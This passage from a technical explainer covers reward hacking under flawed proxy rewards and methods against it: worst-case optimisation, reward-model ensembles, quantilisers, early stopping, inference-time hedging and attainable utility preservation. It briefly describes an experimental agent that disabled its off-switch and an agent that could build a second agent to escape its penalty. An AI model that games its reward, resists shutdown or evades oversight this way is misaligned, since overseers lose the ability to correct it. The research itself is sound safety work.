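- **Glucose:** the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy measures the cost to the patient, and the true reward measures the risk to their health.
- **Tomato:** the agent waters plants on a grid. The proxy includes a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
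- **Language model:** a reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy, and one with 8 billion as the true reward.

In the table below, the reference policy's true reward is 0. The worst case is the lowest reward that any candidate in the correlation set gives the policy, not counting actions the reference policy never took.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
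|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, but it was trained to maximise the worst case. ORPO did better on the true reward in three of the five environments. In Pandemic, it scored below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Linear Max-Min did best in Pandemic, with 3.7, and nearly matched ORPO in Traffic, with 16.5. ORPO's developers also chose its settings by looking at the true reward, an advantage designers wouldn't have in practice.

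Part of the difference in worst cases comes from the classifier. The original ORPO code updated the classifier only a few times per round, which left its ratios inaccurate. When Liu and colleagues trained it more thoroughly, ORPO's worst case improved in all four environments that use a classifier. In Tomato, the worst case reached −1.1, slightly better than Max-Min's, though ORPO's true reward fell from 6.3 to 4.0.

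All five Max-Min policies have negative worst cases, which points to a problem with the training. An agent that copied the reference policy would have a proxy gain of 0 and a divergence of 0, so its worst case would be 0. A perfect optimiser would therefore never choose a policy with a negative worst case. Errors in the estimated ratios are a likely cause in the environments that use a classifier. Because the worst cases are negative, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference policy. All five did improve on it, but the exact rule would have rejected them.

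Linear Max-Min came closer to a guarantee. When the adversary could reweight only the proxy's features, the policy's worst case was 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. But the true reward in both environments includes a feature that the proxy lacks. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary reweight the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

They also tested the trained policies on less adversarial rewards. They drew 1,000 random sets of weights that met the correlation condition for each of several correlation levels, then averaged each policy's results. Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations in both Traffic and Pandemic.

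### Choosing the correlation

Designers rarely know r, so Liu and colleagues trained a policy for each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value whose policy did best in the worst case. They chose 0.3 for Traffic, 0.7 for Pandemic, 0.9 for Glucose, and 0.4 for both Tomato and the language model.

The choice matters a great deal. The table below shows how the Max-Min policies compared with the reference policy on the unscaled true reward.

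| Environment | Reference policy | Values of r that beat it | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3 and 0.4 | −733 | −1,428 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −11.0 | −19.3 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −33,300 | −169,300 |
| Tomato | 6.0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 |

No value of r beat the reference policy in all four environments. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 or 0.4, when nothing is known about r. Such values worked in Traffic and Tomato but produced policies worse than the reference in Pandemic and Glucose. Their own selection method, which requires no knowledge of the true reward, led to a policy that beat the reference in each environment.

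The results at low r are surprising, since assuming a worse proxy should make the agent more cautious and keep it closer to the reference policy. In Traffic, the policy trained at r = 0.1 earned much less than the reference policy and had a worst case of −34,300. This again suggests that training failed to find the policies that score best under the formula.

If designers can obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's actions, they can estimate the correlation r directly. Suppose they label 100 independent actions and find a correlation of 0.4. Fisher's transformation, a standard method, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.55. Cautious designers would use the lower end, 0.22. With a proxy gain of 2, the agent's guarantee would be positive only up to a divergence of 4.2, compared with 4.76 if they used 0.4.

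Liu and colleagues also propose applying minimax regret to r itself, which would avoid having to pick a single value. A policy's regret at each r would be the gap between its worst-case result and the best worst-case result any policy could achieve at that r. Liu and colleagues have not tested the idea.

### Actions the reference policy never takes

The correlation depends only on what the reference policy does. If that policy never takes some action, a candidate reward can assign the action any value without changing the correlation. The worst case then has no limit, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that takes such an action even once.

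In principle, this keeps the agent to familiar actions, because the estimated ratio L should become very large for anything new, but the classifier may fail to detect new actions. In Traffic, the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time on actions that the classifier identified as new, while the Max-Min policy spent none. In Pandemic and Glucose, the classifier found no new actions under any method, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

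Liu and colleagues left these new actions out of the worst cases and reported their frequency separately, because including them would make every policy that took one look equally terrible. Leaving them out can affect which policy looks safer. In Tomato, the better-trained version of ORPO had a worst case 0.28 points above Max-Min's, but it took new actions about three times as often. These actions were so rare under both methods that Max-Min would have the better worst case only if each one could be worth less than about −13,000.

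The restriction can also keep an agent from discovering better actions. If it always avoids actions that the reference policy never tries, it can only change how often it does familiar things. Designers could use a more varied reference policy, and Liu and colleagues did add 10% random actions to the one in Tomato. But designers then need to know how well the proxy works on those actions too.

### Ensembles of reward models

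Developers of language models often use a smaller candidate set, made up of several reward models trained on the same human judgements with different random seeds. The group is called an ensemble. In 2023, Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger introduced three ways to combine the members' scores:

- take the mean
- take the minimum
- take the mean and subtract λ times the variance, where λ is a number that the developers choose.

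In the invented example below, five reward models score three answers to a question, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7.6 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Y | 7, 6, 7, 6, 7 | 6.6 | 6 | 6.45 |
| Z | 9, 9, 8, 9, 9 | 8.8 | 8 | 8.7 |

The mean ranks X above Y, but the other two rules reverse that order because one model gives X a very low score and the models give Y similar scores.

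According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Coste and colleagues used ensembles of three to ten models and found that the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, reached similar conclusions for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. But they found that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. They state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

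*A Unifying Lens* explains what each combination assumes. All three are related to the entropic rule described earlier, in which an adversary incurs a penalty for distorting the credences.

- The mean assumes that uncertainty about the reward can be ignored. That is reasonable if a strong penalty already keeps the language model close to its reference policy.
- The minimum assumes that the reward model could be wrong in any direction, and it discards everything except the lowest score.
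- The variance penalty assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. It also treats λ as a free choice, whereas the theory sets it at 1/(2β), where β is the strength of the adversary's penalty. Hahami and colleagues give the same value to the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

The assumption of a bell curve matters because unusually high scores increase the variance just as unusually low ones do. If four models score an answer 6 and the fifth scores it 13, the variance penalty lowers the result from the average of 7.4 to 2.5, although no model scored it below 6.

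Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members and scores that follow a bell curve, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues add that the penalty is useful only if the variance reflects how wrong the scores are likely to be. Standard training records only which answer a person preferred, so a near tie counts the same as an overwhelming preference. The researchers suggest collecting graded judgements and using a training loss that preserves them. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether the penalty they recommend works better than existing ones.

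*A Unifying Lens* describes some newer methods that don't combine scores from an ensemble. Sun and colleagues (2025) train one reward model to predict a range of possible rewards and penalise the language model when the range is wide. Xu and colleagues (2026) use the reward model's uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a stronger AI judge.

### Errors that every member shares

Answer Z in the table wins under all three rules. Suppose it is long, confident and wrong, and all five models have learned the bias towards long answers described earlier. Their scores agree, so none of the rules reveals the error.

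A simple calculation shows how much a shared error can hide. Suppose each model's error has a variance of σ², and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. With K models,

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

average variance between members = σ² × (1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.8 and there are five models, the mean's error has 84% of the variance of a single model's error, but the variance between models is only 20% of σ². Even an infinite number of models would lower the 84% only to 80% and leave the 20% unchanged. So adding more models trained in the same way does little to reduce or reveal a shared error.

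Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, found a case in which disagreement among reward models was a poor warning of error in the proxy reward. They trained a language model to summarise posts and measured how far the proxy's scores departed from those of a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for human judgement. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily as the proxy's error grew, and using five models did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues think the smaller models probably could not capture people's preferences well.

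Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their language model experiment. They trained five copies of the 70-million-parameter reward model with different seeds and averaged their scores.

| Method | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean of five | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Max-Min | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| ORPO | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The ensemble had the largest proxy gain and the smallest true gain, as one would expect if the five small models had similar flaws. But Liu and colleagues tested only the mean, the least cautious of the three combinations, so the experiment doesn't show how the minimum or the variance penalty would have performed.

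Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, relies on disagreement more heavily. The method assumes that the reward's error tends to grow with two kinds of disagreement, one between several estimates of an action's value and the other between the people who rate the action. The agent chooses the action with the highest

estimated value / (1 + λ × weighted sum of the two disagreements).

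In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that give a tempting reward, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over 100 episodes. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha points out that this drop is intended, since the high reward came from the traps. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so it's unclear from the average how often the agent got there. The raters were also simulated, so the experiment doesn't test whether real people tend to disagree where the reward is wrong.

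The formula also has a flaw when an action's value is negative, because more disagreement then raises the action's score. If λ is 1 and the weighted disagreement is 1, a value of 10 falls to 5, but a value of −10 rises to −5. Singha's proof that disagreement lowers an action's score covers only positive values.

### One worst reward for the whole policy

A variance penalty applies to each answer separately, as if a different reward could be correct for every question. If only one reward is correct, this is too pessimistic. For example, suppose V4 is added to the table of plans, and an agent carries out A half the time and C half the time. A's lowest score is 0, on V3, and C's is 5, on V4, so scoring the plans separately gives an average of 2.5. But V3 and V4 can't both be correct. The policy averages 77.5 on V1, 32.5 on V2, 27.5 on V3 and 32.5 on V4, so its true worst case is 27.5, which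 is better than the worst case of any single plan.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, uses one adversarial reward for the whole policy and doesn't need an ensemble. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer multiplies these by a set of weights to produce a score. AdvPO treats the embedding as reliable and the weights as uncertain. The candidate set contains all weights within a certain distance of the trained ones, with a tighter limit in directions that the training data cover well.

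Zhang and colleagues also give the agent a set of reference answers, such as good answers written by people, and score it by how much it improves on them. The worst case then has a formula:

guaranteed advantage = proxy advantage − b × √(dᵀM⁻¹d).

Here d is the difference between the average embedding of the agent's answers and that of the reference answers, M summarises the embeddings in the training data, and b sets the size of the candidate set. As in the formulas for angles and correlations, the agent is rewarded for raising the proxy and penalised for moving away from known behaviour. The penalty is larger for moves in directions with little training data.

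AdvPO was compared with other methods on two datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries. GPT-4 and human raters judged which method's answers were better. The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Conversations: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31%, 20% | 75%, 18% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with reference answers | 35.5%, 25% | 55%, 39% |
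| Ensemble of three with a variance penalty | 43%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage comes from the reference answers. Its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning falls from 57 percentage points to 16 when both methods use them. Those 16 points are better evidence that the worst-case training itself helps. The comparison with the ensemble is less clear, because each ensemble member had 3 billion parameters and AdvPO's reward model had 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues chose these sizes to keep the total parameter counts similar.

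AdvPO can still miss an error that all the candidate rewards share. Every candidate uses the same embedding, so if the embedding doesn't record whether a summary is accurate, no choice of weights can penalise an inaccurate one. The theorem behind the method avoids this by assuming an infinitely wide network, in which the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. For a real reward model, designers have to check whether such a sum exists with evidence from outside the model, such as human ratings of the trained agent's answers.

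## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

The worst-case rules can choose badly when the true valuation is missing from the candidate set, as maximin did in the example with V4. Designers who can't trust their candidate set can instead limit how hard the agent optimises whatever valuation it has. They need to know, for example, a tolerable way to behave or roughly how far off the proxy is, but they don't need to know in what way it is wrong.

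### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantiliser in 2015. The designers choose a base distribution, which could be a list of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from the actions that remain. It picks from the top 1% if q is 0.01, and imitates the base distribution if q is 1.

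This limits harm that the proxy doesn't measure. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative.

1. The quantiliser drops the actions below the cut-off and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
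2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution.

With q at 0.01, the quantiliser's expected hidden harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If people's ordinary decisions cause an average of $5 of unnoticed damage, the quantiliser's decisions cause an average of at most $500. If one in a million of people's decisions leads to disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's decisions does. The bound holds for any kind of hidden harm, so the designers don't have to guess what the proxy omits.

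Taylor also proved that no other method does better under these conditions. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, the agent gets the highest average proxy score by raising the top-scoring actions to that limit and dropping the rest. A method that raises any action further has a weaker guarantee, because all the hidden harm could come from that action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies this to agents that maximise a weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour. These agents tend to settle on a single action. If people take that action one time in a million, the agent's hidden harm could be a million times their average.

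In the table of four plans, suppose V1 is the proxy and V3 is correct. The base distribution gives C a 60% chance, D 30%, B 9% and A 1%. A plan's hidden cost is the amount by which V1 overstates V3, which is 100 for A, 70 for B, 0 for C and 23 for D.

| q | Average V1 score | Average V3 score | Average hidden cost | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 48.3 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 0.4 | 73.8 | 38.3 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
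| 0.1 | 91 | 18 | 73 | 142 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,420 |

At a setting of 0.01, the agent always carries out A, just as a maximiser would. A limit of 1,420 on harm is useless when no plan can cause more than 100. The guarantee is valuable only if plans drawn from the base distribution rarely cause hidden harm.

Designers also have to choose q. Suppose the base distribution's proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and its average hidden cost is at most 0.5. The top fraction q then averages 100 − 50q on the proxy, so the true value is at least

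100 − 50q − 0.5/q.

This guarantee is 49.5 for pure imitation, rises to 90 when q is 0.1, and falls back to 49.5 when q is 0.01. A forum post, *when to use quantilization*, notes that imitation is best when the proxy scores barely vary, because moving away from the base distribution risks harm for almost no gain.

### When quantilisers fail

The guarantee assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms, or that any benefits it leaves out have a known size limit. Suppose people's actions have hidden benefits averaging 10 points and hidden harms averaging 10 points, so they cancel out. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 could drop every beneficial action and make the harmful ones ten times as common, for a loss of 100 points. If the hidden benefits and harms could be any size, Carey proves that only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harms have a known limit but hidden benefits don't, the best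 guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full maximisation, not anything in between.

MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that the limits multiply across decisions. An agent that makes ten decisions with q at 0.1 could make some sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. The agent could avoid this by choosing a whole plan at once, but the designers would then need a base distribution over whole plans.

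Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies:

- **Mountain Car:** the car should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right.
- **Hopper:** a robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward.
- **Video Pinball:** the player should score well without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy counts points however the player earns them.

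Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The hopper, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers, neural networks trained to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations, achieved higher true rewards than the maximisers in every task.

Quantilisers did less well against networks that copied all the demonstrations. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applies. Small samples may have contributed, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four games.

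### Stopping training early

Training raises the proxy reward step by step, so designers can also stop it partway. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric picture, in which the true reward may start to fall once the agent has to slide along a face of the polytope. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They should stop at the first policy for which the next step satisfies

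rise in proxy reward / distance between the two occupancy measures < sin θ × size of the proxy reward.

The size is the length of the proxy's vector after removing any component that no policy can affect.

To see why, let φ be the angle between the step and the proxy. The left-hand side is the proxy's size multiplied by cos φ. The angle between the step and the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The step could lower the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos φ being less than sin θ. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so a correct implementation needs the version above.

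In the example of easy and hard jobs, the proxy counts all jobs, so its size is √2. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The agent first goes from no jobs to one of each kind, which raises the proxy by 2 over a distance of 1.41, a rate of 1.41. Replacing the hard job with two easy ones would raise the proxy by 1 over a distance of 2.24, a rate of 0.45. This is below the threshold, so the agent stops with a true reward of 1 instead of going on to 0. If the designers had assumed an angle of 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.37, which is below 0.45, and the agent would have carried on.

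Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same small environments as before. It prevented every drop in the true reward, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The rule loses a lot of reward because it stops the agent as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise. In most of the experiments there was no drop to prevent. There is also none in the jobs example if the proxy gives three points for a hard job and one for an easy job. An agent that maximised this proxy would do 1.5 hard jobs, the best possible result. With θ at the correct 18.4 degrees, the rule stops the agent at 1.29.

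If θ is set too high, the only loss is in reward, but if it is set too low, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule. The designers also have to estimate the occupancy measures, which can be slow and noisy in a large environment. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the rule to decide when to gather more information about the true reward, after which training could continue on an improved proxy.

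### A little optimisation with a crude proxy

Besides their lower bound on the information a safe proxy needs, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts from a reference mixture, which gives equal probability to every policy that looks best before anyone knows the environment or the true reward. It then chooses the mixture of policies that maximises

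λ × average proxy reward − KL divergence from the reference mixture,

where λ sets how hard it optimises.

They prove that, however few bits of information a proxy is allowed to contain, some such proxy and some positive λ make the agent do better on average than the reference mixture. The theorem assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes. It also assumes some chance that the policies in the reference mixture differ in true value, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them.

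An invented example shows how the strength of optimisation matters. Suppose 1,000 policies initially look equally good. Of these, 500 have a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1, and 499 have a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. The last has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 5. The agent's best mixture gives each policy a probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward).

| λ | Average true reward |
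|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 |
| 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.432 |
| 2 | −0.748 |

At first the agent mostly shifts towards the 500 good policies, but at a λ of 2 it picks the disastrous policy 84% of the time.

The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and strength exist but not how to find them, and the improvement may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues name two common ways to limit an AI system in practice: keeping its policy close to a base policy and stopping its learning early. They warn that both also limit how much value the system can produce.

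### Hedging when a model answers

Developers can also limit optimisation after training, at the stage known as inference, when a model answers a question. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use "hedging" to mean choosing the strength of selection so as not to rely too much on high proxy scores. They study three methods:

- **Best-of-n**, described earlier, returns the highest-scoring of n answers.
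- **Soft best-of-n** writes n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its proxy score. If λ is 0, every answer has an equal chance. If λ is very large, the method is the same as best-of-n.
- **Best-of-Poisson** writes a random number of answers, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest score.

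Khalaf and colleagues introduced best-of-Poisson because it has only one setting and achieves a nearly optimal trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. When the proxy scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the minimum for the same average score.

Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee as a quantiliser. It can return an answer only if one of the n attempts produces it, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single attempt. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. The quantiliser's answers score slightly higher on the proxy, averaging the 99.5th percentile instead of the 99th.

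To tune the strength, developers need both proxy and true scores for a sample of answers. The true scores might come from a reward model that takes too much compute to use all the time. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then searches for the strength at which a small increase would no longer change the average true score. For soft best-of-n, this is the point where proxy and true scores are no longer correlated among the answers the method selects.

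For example, suppose the true score equals the proxy percentile up to the 90th, but answers above that are worthless. The average true score under best-of-n is then

100 × n/(n + 1) × 0.9^(n + 1).

The average is 40.5 with one answer, peaks at 49.2 with three, then falls to 28.5 with ten and 3.7 with thirty. With these scores, developers should use best-of-3.

Under best-of-n, the average true reward can change direction more than once as n increases. Suppose an answer's true reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, where u is its proxy percentile as a fraction. The best-of-n average is then n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100), which peaks at n = 4, falls until n is about 26 and then rises again. This contradicts Khalaf and colleagues' claim that under best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, the average changes direction at most once for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. The claim does hold if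 the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as it would if only the highest scores were misleading. Developers should therefore check the true scores across the whole range of strengths rather than accept the first peak.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for only the top few per cent. When the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once there were about 50 or more samples.

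They also trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger model, which served as the true reward. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased, tuning found the peak. When more optimisation always lowered the true reward, the best choice was to ignore the proxy and use the model's ordinary answers.

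### Attainable utility preservation

An agent can also do harm by making it impossible to pursue other goals later. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine because of a flawed reward, correcting the reward won't repair the machine. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals.

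The designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which need not include the true one. For each auxiliary reward i, let Qᵢ(a) be the most the agent could go on to earn after taking action a. The agent then maximises

main reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(do nothing).

Suppose that after doing nothing, a robot could still earn 10 points from painting and 20 from assembling parts. If it instead takes a shortcut that damages a machine, these fall to 8 and 4. The changes add up to 18, or 0.6 of the original 30. Multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.4, a large part of a main reward of 1. A longer route that leaves the machine alone has almost no penalty.

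Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a different side effect to avoid. An agent that planned ahead with the full penalty got the best outcome in all five, while variants with a different penalty failed in revealing ways:

- An agent penalised only for reducing its abilities disabled its off-switch, because staying on preserved them.
- An agent penalised for any difference from the starting state stopped a pallet that was already moving when it should have left it alone.
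- An agent compared with a world in which it had never acted rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back so that it broke.

The full version avoids the last two problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards didn't have to be relevant, and five randomly generated ones were enough. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that damage tends to make many different goals harder to achieve at once, including the true one.

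*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent has to build or remove patterns of cells without disturbing fragile green ones. Here AUP used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with ordinary reinforcement learning.

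| Task | Side effects under AUP | Reward under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as many | About the same |

With a simpler penalty for any change from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in two of the four tasks but earned less reward in all four. AUP works through the reward the agent learns from, so the agent can still do damage while it is learning.

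The penalty's strength, λ, is hard to choose. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was high. In the grid worlds, it never reached the goal if λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the goal was worth only 1 − λ. Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts the penalty during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. The baseline and the measure of change are also difficult to choose in practice (*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, 2021).

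An agent might also get around the penalty by building a second agent that pursues the main goal while holding the first one's abilities steady. The penalty would then stay low even as the world changed. The penalty is also low for harms that barely affect what the agent can do. A household robot that read its owner's diary and told the neighbours could still cook, clean and repair things as well as before.

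### What each method needs and gives up

| Method | What designers need | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | A base distribution that rarely causes hidden harm, and a limit on hidden benefits | Actions the base distribution never includes, and some of the proxy gain |
| Early stopping | An upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward | On average, 10% to 44% of the reward in small test environments |
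| Weak optimisation of a crude proxy | A suitable proxy and strength, which the theorem doesn't identify | Most of what a more capable agent could achieve |
| Hedging at inference | True scores for a sample of answers | Little if the sample is representative, apart from the cost of scoring it |
| Attainable utility preservation | Auxiliary rewards, a safe way of doing nothing, and a penalty strength | Useful actions that greatly change what the agent can do |

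Designers who can obtain true scores should usually tune the strength of optimisation directly, because they can then measure its effect instead of assuming it. But a sample may not include rare disasters. If one answer in 100,000 is disastrous, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and the tuning would then not reflect the danger.

The quantiliser's guarantee covers rare disasters, even ones nobody has seen, if the designers can put an upper limit on how often the base distribution produces them. A team using best-of-n could therefore use a sample to choose n and use this limit to cap it. If its model gives a disastrous answer at most once in 100,000 attempts, and the team will accept a risk of one in 10,000, it should choose from no more than ten answers, even if the sample suggests that a larger number would score better.
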